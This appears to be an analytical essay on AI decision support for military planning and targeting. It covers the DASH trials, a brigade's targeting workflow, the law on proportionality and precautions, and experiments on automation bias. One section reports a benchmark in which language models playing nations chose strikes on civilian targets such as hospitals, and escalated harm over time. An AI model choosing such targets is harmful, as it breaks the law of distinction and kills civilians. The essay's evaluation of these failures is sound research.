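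In 2025 the U.S. Air Force tested planning software in three trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second, DASH-2, six companies and one military team had two weeks in Las Vegas to build tools that choose the best available weapon system for an identified target. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025) reports that the machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in one hour.

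Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that led the trials, was more cautious. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says the software generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three, but the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he says the software might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. The rest of the plan might look fine, so an officer would have to know both the weapon and the weather to notice the mistake.

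Software can also repeat a mistake that a human planner might make only once. A program without a rule for cloud, for example, may spoil every plan that needs a clear sky. In one case in DASH-2, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and the Department of War reports that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. Developers can therefore easily fix this kind of error once they find it, but a cut-off leader who discovers it in the field cannot contact them.

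DASH-3, held in September 2025, required more complete courses of action and included American, Canadian and British personnel. According to *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's account for the Air Force, the software produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. These figures compare the best tool with typical humans, and Henley gives no viability score for the average tool or the best human team, either of which would allow a fairer comparison.

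The winning company also prepared the data beforehand. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the trial, explains in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the company normalised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The human participants received the same material, about 20 pages, and had to remember it under deliberate time pressure. Many of the problems fell outside their normal training. One participant had two years of training and no experience with electronic warfare.

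These conditions make the trial a poor test of how experts plan familiar operations, but they resemble those of a junior leader who suddenly faces a problem that a specialist would normally handle. People in the trial forgot or misremembered details, while the best software retained everything. A lieutenant working alone could benefit from that recall if somebody had already entered the right details.

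DASH-3 did not fully test the weakness that Claude had described. The simulation could not properly include weather, so organisers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, but he told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's planning model. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. None of these accounts mentions a test with the tools cut off from a network.

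### Time saved and time spent checking

Faster planning shortens only part of the decision cycle. Suppose the whole cycle takes 40 minutes and planning takes 19 of them, the figure for humans in DASH-3. If software cuts planning to one minute, planning becomes 19 times as fast, but the whole cycle still takes 22 minutes, which is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant planning would leave 21 minutes for finding the enemy, passing messages and moving soldiers, so any further savings have to come from those steps.

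Checking the plans can use up the time saved. DASH-2 yielded 6,000 solutions for 20 problems, or 300 per problem. If an officer needed only ten seconds to check each one, checking all 300 would take 50 minutes, longer than the original 40-minute cycle. Nobody would read them all, so the software would have to shorten the list first.

A short list shortens the review but gives the software's ranking more influence, because the leader never sees the plans it left out. Ten seconds is also very little time to notice that a weapon will not work through cloud. If the leader instead receives three plans and spends two minutes on each, the cycle takes 28 minutes and runs about 1.4 times as fast as before. That is still a useful gain if the leader actually checks the plans rather than simply accepting a polished one.

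### The 82nd Airborne in Operation Epic Fury

The 1st Brigade Combat Team of the 82nd Airborne Division had to make such systems work in a real campaign when it deployed in support of Operation Epic Fury, under the American command responsible for the Middle East. One of its soldiers writes in War on the Rocks that, before the brigade began connecting its systems, junior paratroopers with less than a year of experience in drone targeting watched live video and wrote the coordinates of possible targets in notebooks. They passed the coordinates by voice through several command posts to the firing units. Every handoff took time and kept a soldier busy copying numbers.

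The brigade tried sending requests directly to the firing units, bypassing some command posts. This shortened the route, but soldiers still relayed the data by voice and by hand, and more of the traffic reached the same few people. The brigade also spent about 3,500 working hours connecting and testing its systems.

The resulting process was only partly digital and remained too slow for combat. Drone video and target data could reach a secure cloud, but operators had to check and correct the data and then pass targets to the artillery systems by hand. The brigade had access to Maven but could connect only some of its sensors and digital systems. Changing how data moved between systems could require weeks of approvals, and engineers were not always available. The soldier acknowledges that approvals protect the network from attack and reduce targeting errors, and proposes letting division commanders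 grant more of them.

The brigade's experience helps explain why the DASH results may not carry over to the field. In Las Vegas, a company prepared the data before timing began. The brigade had to do this kind of work itself and had not finished after 3,500 hours. A tool that writes a plan in one minute would not have shortened the time the brigade's paratroopers spent reading out coordinates. The partly digital chain also depended on the cloud, so jamming could have forced the brigade back to notebooks and whatever voice radio still worked.

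The brigade's soldier points out that one brigade cannot represent the whole Army. The 25th Infantry Division demonstrated a fully digital chain from sensor to gun, but it had dedicated funding and engineers and did much of the work in training. Larger headquarters report greater gains. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in 2022 to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also cite media reports that credit Maven with helping to sustain the high pace of strikes in Epic Fury. Higher headquarters could therefore be using fast software while lower units in the same campaign write coordinates by hand. A cut-off platoon or company has far fewer people than a brigade to clean data and connect systems, so it would depend even more on others to prepare them.

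### Whether speed wins fights

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), James Johnson argues that armed forces have taken the wrong lesson from Boyd's decision cycle. He objects to "rapid looping", which means trying to gain an advantage mainly by going through the cycle faster. Boyd wanted the faster rhythm of small units to fit within the slower rhythm of higher levels, so that the whole force stayed coherent. A platoon that can plan an attack in one minute might destroy a bridge that its brigade needs the next morning, and the brigade could not stop it if the platoon were out of contact.

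Johnson also expects AI to increase the burden on junior leaders. While fighting, they would have to judge whether the software's predictions are reliable, whether its proposals are ethical and whether the system needs adjusting. Under pressure to act quickly, they might alter the software without permission or come into conflict with the rest of the force. His argument is conceptual and includes no trial of junior leaders using such tools. *WARBENCH* results support one part of it, since even the strongest model handled contradictory reports badly.

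Slow decisions also cause problems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the 72-hour American process for planning air strikes. Even when it works perfectly, aircraft hit a target three or four days after higher headquarters gives its guidance. Commanders keep a few aircraft ready for urgent targets, but too few to handle dozens of sudden changes. One of them saw this repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much of the planning is matching aircraft, crews, tankers, call signs and radio frequencies, and software could do a good deal of it without weakening anyone's understanding of the war.

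The brigade's notebooks are similar. Copying coordinates by hand adds nothing to a leader's orientation, so removing that delay would save time with little harm to judgement. Johnson accepts that automation is generally an asset when the information is good and the judgements are fairly predictable. His criticism applies much more strongly to the time leaders spend working out what the enemy is doing, or whether an attack still serves the commander's intent. If software cuts this time, leaders may plan faster but misunderstand the problem they are planning for.

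None of this evidence directly shows that faster planning wins fights. The DASH accounts report the speed and viability of plans, and the soldier from the 82nd describes delays without measuring their effect on the outcome. Speed matters when an enemy gun will move in five minutes and the response takes ten. If the response already takes three, cutting it to one may gain little, and the leader might do better to use those two minutes for another look with the drone. The captain facing the mortar in the farm compound could receive a plan in seconds and still lack both a recent count of the civilians and the authority to approve the strike.

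## What the law asks about necessity and proportionality, and what software can supply

The captain whose platoon is under mortar fire has to respect two limits. Her orders forbid any strike that she expects to harm civilians, though a superior could relax that limit. The law of war sets another limit, which no superior can relax. A lawful strike may therefore still exceed her authority. To apply the legal limit, she has to answer several questions, and software can help much more with some than with others.

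### The legal tests

Most of the modern rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 52(2) allows attacks on objects only if they are military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A farm is normally a civilian object, but it gains a military use when a mortar crew fires from its yard. It may become civilian again minutes after the crew drives away.

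The rule of proportionality, in Article 51(5)(b), prohibits an attack if the captain expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage she expects. The treaty gives no number or ratio for "excessive". Because the rule applies to her expectations, a child's death does not by itself show that she broke it if she had good reason to believe the compound was empty. An attack that she expects to kill eight civilians for almost no advantage is unlawful even if her shells miss.

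Article 57 adds precautions. Commanders must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including troop movements. Before an attack, they must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must warn civilians if circumstances permit. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must attack the one that endangers civilians least. Neuman (2017) argues in *Considering the Principle of Precautions* that military lawyers should teach these duties before proportionality, because a commander cannot know how much harm to expect until she has chosen the weapon, the aim point and the time. Neuman once headed the Israeli military's international law department, but he spoke in a personal capacity.

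Military necessity both permits force and limits it. The captain may attack the mortar crew because silencing the mortar helps to defeat the enemy, but she may not shell the farm in revenge after the crew has left. She also cannot use necessity to justify an attack that another rule forbids. The treaty's rules already allow for military needs, since they require only feasible precautions and tolerate some civilian harm. If necessity could override these rules, commanders would count the same military need twice.

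To judge necessity, the captain has to know what the operation is for. A route-planning program might show that her platoon could get out of the mortar's range in eight minutes. Whether leaving would defeat the operation's purpose depends on the commander's intent, and possibly on events since the radio failed that she has not heard about.

The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but they are still bound by customary law, which grows out of what states generally do and accept as law. Neuman says custom widely requires some precautions, but that states disagree about their exact scope and wording. The International Committee of the Red Cross finds the rules on the conduct of hostilities both in the Protocol and in parallel customary law, which covers civil wars as well as wars between states. It also matches the duties in Article 57 to seven customary rules from its own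 study of state practice. An American captain therefore faces much the same questions as an officer whose country has joined the treaty, with more room for argument about details.

### Who owes the duty

Article 57 places the duties to verify the target, choose suitable weapons and refrain from excessive attacks on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and mentions no rank. When Switzerland ratified the Protocol in 1982, it entered a reservation under which the article's whole second paragraph, which contains these duties, bound only commanding officers at battalion level and above. The paragraph would therefore not have bound a Swiss captain commanding a company. Switzerland withdrew the reservation on 17 June 2005, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions* (2005).

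Neuman sees no reason to read a rank limit into the text. In his view, the duty falls on whoever has both the authority and the practical ability to take a precaution. Sometimes only a senior headquarters has both, but a soldier who carries out an attack may also have to check the target if that is feasible. So if a battalion commander's orders let a captain decide on attacks when communications fail, the captain also becomes the person who must verify, minimise and weigh. She must do so without the lawyers and intelligence officers who would have helped the battalion commander.

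Even after someone has decided to attack, Article 57 requires forces to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, Quéguiner (2006), then a legal adviser at the ICRC writing in his own name, reads this as a personal obligation on every member of the armed forces. He notes that the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol applies the duty primarily to the people who carry out attacks.

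Two cases from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia show how this works. In one, a pilot who had released a guided weapon at a radar noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into some woods. In the other, planners began to doubt that a convoy under attack was purely military. They suspended the strikes for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and cancelled the operation after a report of civilian vehicles among the military ones. Quéguiner praises the pause but adds that the planners might still be liable for not having these doubts before the first strikes.

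Lawyers disagree about how far the duty to weigh harm extends down the ranks. Some argue that a tank driver in a large coordinated attack cannot stop to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, because the advantage comes from the whole operation. Destroying one bridge, for example, may achieve little if the aim is to cut every crossing over a river. On this view, responsibility rests with those who gave the orders. Quéguiner accepts that the operation must be judged as a whole, but argues that the driver may not ignore what he sees. If fleeing civilians have taken shelter under the bridge, the driver must at least hold fire so they can leave, or ask for confirmation of the order.

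A lieutenant cut off from higher command often cannot ask about a doubtful target. In Quéguiner's example, an aircrew finds a protective emblem, such as a red cross, on a target. The crew should suspend the attack, report what they have seen and request confirmation that the target is military. Without that confirmation, the attack has to stay suspended. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant who discovers that a target looks civilian cannot treat the lack of a reply as permission to continue.

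### What a reasonable commander would check

The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded in the captain's position, with the information reasonably available at the time. An honest belief does not protect her if no reasonable commander would have shared it. But she does not have to be right, and later discoveries do not count against her. According to the Red Cross commentary, commanders have a fairly broad margin of judgement and should use common sense and good faith.

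The standard for precautions is similar. A precaution is feasible if it is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, which include both humanitarian and military considerations. Neuman says that commanders never need absolute certainty about a target, and lists what they should consider when deciding whether to check further:

- how likely it is that the original identification was wrong, and whether another check would settle the doubt;
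- how old the information is;
- how long the check would take, and whether the delay would endanger the mission;
- how many civilians would suffer if the identification were wrong;
- what else the drones and other sensors are needed for.

The age of intelligence matters more for some targets than for others. Neuman contrasts a bunker that took years to build, which may still be a military objective months after the last report, with a house where a senior fighter stayed several days ago. The captain's five-hour-old civilian count is more like the report on the house, because a family can leave or return to a farm in minutes. The mortar needs little verification while it is firing, but the captain is unsure who else is in the compound, so a few minutes of drone video could be worth having even if the drone cannot see inside the house. Her soldiers' safety also counts, and Neuman treats preserving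 the force as a legitimate reason to reject a precaution that would put them at much greater risk.

The law can expect more of a commander who has better tools. Neuman says that a commander with live surveillance over a target has to use it to check earlier intelligence. Quéguiner says that forces need not own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but must use the most effective means reasonably available to them. If the captain's tablet can search drone video for people, a reasonable commander may therefore have to use it. If she loses the network, fewer checks are feasible, but she still has to make those that are.

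Software that classifies targets can also create false confidence. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes an invented case in which a submarine's software cannot decide whether a fishing boat is civilian or military. A heat map over the image shows the operator that the boat's harpoon pushed the software towards "military". The operator can recognise this as a mistake because they know what a harpoon on a fishing boat is for. Both organisations want a human to remain the sole decision-maker in such systems.

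According to a Human Rights Watch report that Quéguiner cites, American assessments of likely civilian harm in the 2003 invasion of Iraq usually worked well for targets planned in advance but badly for targets that appeared suddenly. There was no time to assess sudden targets precisely, and this often led to disproportionate bombing. Junior leaders mostly face sudden targets, so a tool that gave them a decent estimate in thirty seconds would address a known cause of civilian deaths. That is a stronger legal argument for decision support than speed alone.

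### Estimating civilian harm

A collateral damage estimate combines two kinds of forecast, one about the weapon and one about the people. The calculation can be quite simple. Let *N* be the number of civilians who use the compound, *q* the chance that they are still there, and *p* the chance that the chosen weapon would kill a person who is there. Then

expected deaths = *N* × *q* × *p*.

Suppose the captain has a count of three to eight civilians, thinks there is an even chance that they have left, and has a weapon that would kill 60% of the people in the compound. The expected number of deaths is 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 at the low end and 8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.4 at the high end. These averages can mislead her because a family usually leaves together. The likelier outcomes are either no deaths or between about two and five, which she would not see on a screen that displayed only "0.9".

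Software can estimate *p* well. Engineers can test how far fragments travel and how walls absorb a blast, and the results remain valid when the radio fails. *q* is much harder to estimate. If the captain had good reason to put the chance that the civilians are still there at 10% instead of 50%, the estimate would fall to between 0.2 and 0.5 deaths, but a program without fresh information cannot determine which figure is right. It may also miss some of the harm, because models of this kind often leave out secondary explosions, which the ammunition kept near a mortar crew could cause.

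Software can also compare ways of carrying out the attack, which the duty to choose means and methods requires. If a smaller weapon would kill 20% of the people present, the estimate falls from 0.9–2.4 deaths to 0.3–0.8. Neuman mentions changing the aim point, the angle at which a bomb enters a house, or the fuse, since a delay of a few milliseconds can reduce fragmentation. In other situations, a sniper might replace a howitzer. Quéguiner describes how pilots in the 1991 Gulf War were advised to attack city bridges lengthwise, so that bombs released too early or too late would fall in the river and not on houses. A program could work through dozens of such options while the captain was moving her platoon under cover, and it would not need a definition of "excessive" to do so.

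Armed forces have also used these estimates to decide who must approve a strike. Under an American system, a strike needed approval from much higher up if its expected civilian deaths exceeded a set number, known as the non-combatant casualty value. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites thresholds of 30 in Iraq in 2003 and 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018. They determined who had to make the judgement but were never a legal test, since a strike below the threshold could be excessive and one above it could be lawful. The captain's limit of zero also determines who must decide, and it works only if somebody more senior can be reached.

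### Weighing harm against advantage

Once the captain has an estimate of the harm, she has to judge how much military advantage she would gain by silencing the mortar. The table below varies both. Its entries assume she has already taken all feasible precautions. They are plausible judgements, but a lawyer might dispute several of them.

| Civilian deaths she expects | The mortar is almost out of shells and her platoon is safe behind a ridge | The mortar is hitting her platoon, which cannot move | The mortar also blocks the only bridge that can get a trapped battalion out tonight |
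|---|---|---|---|
| None | Proportionate | Proportionate | Proportionate |
| Two | Excessive | Reasonable commanders may disagree | Probably proportionate |
| Eight | Clearly excessive | Probably excessive | Reasonable commanders may disagree |

Software can help the captain find the right row. It can also give her some help with the column, for instance by estimating how many shells the crew has left, how many of her soldiers would be hit in the next hour, or how likely the strike is to succeed. Raising the chance of success can put more civilians at risk. Neuman recounts an Israeli air strike on a house where the leaders of an armed group were meeting. To limit civilian harm, the attackers hit only one floor, and the leaders were on another. A program could have estimated the chance of success for hitting one floor and for hitting the whole building, but it could not have worked out from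 those two percentages how many more civilian deaths the better chance was worth.

The proportionality rule can be written as a formula that forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm, *H*, is greater than *k* × *A*, where *A* is the military advantage and *k* is the amount of civilian harm that one unit of advantage can justify. Suppose a program gives the destruction of the mortar 40 points out of 100, and the expected harm is 2.4 deaths. The attack is allowed if *k* is 0.1, which sets the limit at four deaths, but forbidden if *k* is 0.05, which sets it at two. The drone video, terrain data and weapon tables give no reason to prefer either value of *k*, and the treaty does not specify one. The score of 40 also depends on a judgement, because military advantage has no natural unit. Even *H* requires a choice, because the rule covers injuries and damaged homes as well as deaths, and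 somebody has to decide how much each should count.

A developer could try to learn *k* from past strikes. With enough records, a model could estimate how many civilian deaths commanders have accepted for each kind of target, but its estimates would reflect those commanders' mistakes and the political pressures of their wars. A cautious army could instead choose a low *k* and build it into the software before deployment. That may be sensible, but the people who chose the number would have made the judgement, without knowing about the farm.

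Isolation affects the estimate of military advantage as well as the civilian count. If the trapped battalion got out by another road two hours ago, the bridge no longer matters much tonight, and the captain should be looking at a different column. Her software still has the old plan and will rate the mortar by it. Since advantage can depend on the attack as a whole, a leader who sees only her own part may also underrate a target that matters to someone else.

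### A simulation of proportionality

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, attempted to simulate a person and an AI system assessing proportionality together. In their scenario, planners want to use a cyber attack to disable an air-defence network in a coastal city for an hour so that aircraft can get through. The attack might also cut off hospital data links and maritime traffic control. The model tracks six quantities over time: the person's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared understanding of the situation, the person's trust in the AI, the authority given to the AI, and the person's mental workload.

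Each quantity rises or falls according to an equation. Authority, for example, changes at the rate

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared understanding − 0.25 × uncertainty.

At the start, trust is 0.40, shared understanding 0.25 and uncertainty 0.35, so authority grows at a rate of 0.18. For about the first half hour, the person and the AI learn from each other and the proportionality score stays slightly above zero. Then trust collapses, the AI loses its authority, and the score turns negative. The score is positive for 44% of the hour. Maathuis and Cools treat this as failing the legal test, so the planners would have to delay, replan or abort.

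The 44% is very weak evidence of whether the attack would be proportionate. In the model, military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI has, so the advantage falls when the person stops trusting the AI. The real advantage of disabling an air-defence network depends on the aircraft that need to get through, whoever does the planning. The 44% is also a share of the hour, which is an odd measure for a legal rule. A commander would have received a yes at minute 20 and a no at minute 50, though neither the target nor the hospital had changed.

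The inputs are also assumptions, since Maathuis and Cools chose the starting values and weights by hand. No officer or lawyer judged the attack for comparison. Their text gives equations for the six quantities but not for the score itself. As printed, one equation makes workload fall faster when the person does more work manually, which seems to reverse the effect they describe. The simulation is more useful for studying how trust and delegated authority might interact under uncertainty, which is mainly what they designed it for.

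### Language models choosing targets

Drinkall tested what language models do when they can choose targets themselves. In each simulation, one model ran all six fictional nations in an air conflict. In each of 14 turns, every nation chose three actions from a list of 30. Half of the actions were strikes, with five each on military targets, "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 through 30 simulations each, split evenly between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

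| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | about two thirds | about one third | about one sixth |
| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Each simulation involves 252 choices (six nations taking three actions in each of 14 turns), so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4% of the time. That is still a serious failure, because deliberately attacking a hospital or refugee camp that nobody is using for military purposes is unlawful whatever advantage it brings. In the number of civilian targets struck, only the gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically significant, so the other differences between models may be due to chance. The choice of region made little difference.

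Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target a casualty value based on the average death toll of three real attacks, from 5 for a bridge on a supply route to 221 for a residential area. The models chose more harmful strikes as the conflict went on, with the average value rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A planning tool that performed well in its first few answers might do worse later in a long operation.

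The benchmark mainly tests distinction, the duty to attack only military objectives. It does not test proportionality, because it does not measure the military advantage of a strike. Strikes on military targets had no casualty value, so bombing a command bunker beside a block of flats would have looked blameless. A dual-use strike does not indicate illegality either, because the law has no such category, and a power station is either a military objective or a civilian object. Drinkall acknowledges that filling half the list with strikes may have encouraged aggression. The models were also playing governments, whose choices are very different from a lieutenant's.

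All three models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. But the small laptop models in the *WARBENCH* tests had a similar weakness, and their performance matters more to a cut-off leader than that of the best model in a data centre. The models mostly failed to recognise that hospitals are off limits, which developers can test for and may well fix, including with software that vetoes unlawful attacks. Even if a model never chose a hospital, developers would still have to show that it could handle the middle of the captain's table.

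### People disagree too

Human judgement sets a high standard for software only if people judge well. *Unreliable Protection* (2020), an experiment by Daniel Statman and colleagues, found wide disagreement among experts making proportionality decisions. If experts who have time to think cannot agree on how many civilian deaths are acceptable in an attack, it seems unfair to reject software because it cannot find the right answer. A program would at least treat similar cases alike, unaffected by fear or a desire for revenge.

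Experienced legal specialists working from the same article disagree even about the earlier steps. Quéguiner criticises American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003, which relied partly on tracing satellite phones, and holds that an attack on a particular person requires definite knowledge of that person's name and function. Neuman asks for reasonable certainty, and would let a commander with reliable intelligence skip further checks if the chance to strike is about to pass. The two could give opposite advice to a commander with good but incomplete evidence and ten minutes to act.

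This argument weakens the claim that only a human can apply the rule, but disagreement about hard cases doesn't excuse a model that gets easy ones wrong, as the models in Drinkall's simulations did. People disagree about the middle of the captain's table but agree about most of the corners. Nobody defends killing eight civilians to silence a mortar that is nearly out of shells, for example. Consistency is useful only if the answer is reasonable. A program with one bad value of *k* would make the same mistake in every company that carried it, whereas the mistakes of a thousand officers using different values would vary.

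The usual reply is that a person can answer for the judgement. Drinkall quotes the lawyer Marco Sassòli as saying that international humanitarian law is addressed only to human beings. The captain can explain what she knew about the compound, why she thought the mortar mattered and which alternatives she rejected. Her superiors or a court can then decide whether a reasonable commander could have agreed. A program can print reasons too, but nobody can discipline or prosecute it. If the captain adopted its recommendation without making her own judgement, she would still have to answer for the program's.

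Accountability, however, is a reason for a person to make the decision, and does not show that people decide well. It does little for the civilians in the compound if the officer can explain afterwards why she killed them. If trials showed that officers with software stayed within the range of reasonable judgements more often than officers without it, the need for an accountable person would be no reason to withhold the software.

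Dalrymple's claim that AI cannot comprehend necessity and proportionality therefore combines several claims, some stronger than others. Software can in principle estimate blast effects, spot people in a video and compare weapons, though how accurately it does so on old data is an open question. Military advantage is partly a matter of fact, and better information about the enemy and the plan would improve a program's estimate of it. But deciding from those facts whether the harm is "excessive" requires a value judgement for which no measurement exists, and more computing power will not provide one.

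Software might still give good advice on that step. A language model might learn, without any formula, to produce verdicts and reasons that experienced commanders and lawyers accept as reasonable. Some lawyers go further and argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not specify who or what must perform it. Neither the simulation nor Drinkall's benchmark tests whether models can give such advice. A suitable test would have officers and models judge the same attacks, vary the civilian count and the military advantage separately, and check whether the models' answers fall within the range of the officers' answers. For junior leaders, it would also have to use models that run without a network and include cases in which the civilian count is hours old and the reason for the attack may no longer apply.

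## How people use machine advice under time pressure

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have prompted doubt. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to think it more reliable than one's own judgement. A cut-off junior leader risks both mistakes because she has to decide alone when to believe the software.

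### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a leader acts on a wrong recommendation, such as an alert that labels a farmer's truck as a rocket launcher. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the software raised no alert. For instance, she might not check a tree line because her tablet shows it as empty.

Both automation bias and algorithm aversion have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot air-defence batteries killed three friendly airmen. The automated tracking and identification systems failed, and the units' practice was to leave the automated settings on. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) recounts that the ship's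 combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Whether a leader should follow the software depends on which of them is more accurate. Suppose a platoon leader has to decide whether a vehicle is hostile. She is right 70% of the time, the software is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that she is the one who is right is

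(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21,

so she should usually follow the software. If the link fails and old data reduce the software's accuracy to 60%, her chance of being right in a disagreement rises to about 0.61, and she should usually trust herself. A leader who went on following the software out of habit would now be wrong in most disagreements. One who had ignored it from the start would have been wrong in about four out of five while the link worked.

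A junior leader's circumstances should make it harder to tell these situations apart. Checking a recommendation takes attention, and a tired leader has less to spare. She may accept the advice as a shortcut, or ignore it because reading the reasons is too much effort. Time pressure could have either effect for the same reason. Inexperience matters because it affects self-confidence. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people with little self-confidence relied more on AI, while very confident people rejected its input unfairly. A lieutenant on her own has no colleague who might notice either mistake.

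Better software does not remove automation bias. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more such errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A leader who has seen the software succeed many times sees little reason to check it the next time.

### Experiments on identifying targets

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers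 made the recommendation right or wrong at random.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% among those with the most. The estimates for people with the most background are uncertain because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. People were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch in harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the study cannot isolate the effect of time pressure.

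Switching is also not always a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. They were civilians answering a survey, not trained sergeants who know the enemy's vehicles.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which people could verify the answer by looking carefully. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the civilians, after adjusting for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

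The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap between cadets and civilians, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and the civilians took the survey three years before the cadets. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. A statistical adjustment may not fully correct for that difference, because the civilians were largely guessing.

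Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure looks inflated because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, so a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected good advice. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, of which about 44%, or roughly 519, came with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516 rounds. The experiment therefore gives no usable estimate of how often future officers ignore advice they need.

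These cadets will become second lieutenants, so they are the closest of these samples to junior leaders. But they took the survey for a little extra course credit, and their median completion time was 12 minutes. The experiment tested only errors of commission. A cut-off platoon leader may be at least as likely to make errors of omission, because her software will raise fewer alerts once outside data stop arriving.

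*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, then showed them eight images in succession for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

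| | 135 people at a university | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final identification correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

People's first answers were usually right, so the robot's random objections were usually wrong, and following them made people less accurate. The adviser hardly needed to be friendly or humanlike to sway people. In the online experiment, they changed their identifications 65.1% of the time when the adviser was a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

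Participants were unsure of their initial answers, rating their confidence at about 55 out of 100. In the university experiment, those who kept their answer after a disagreement had an initial confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who changed it. Nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right, so they had little chance to discover that the advice was worthless. It is fairly reasonable for someone who is almost guessing to defer to a machine that can supposedly process images. The experiment is good evidence that uncertain people defer heavily, but weak evidence that they would ignore something they could plainly see. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedure and was not particularly stressful. Participants could take as long as they liked over the unmarked image, so this deference did not require time pressure.

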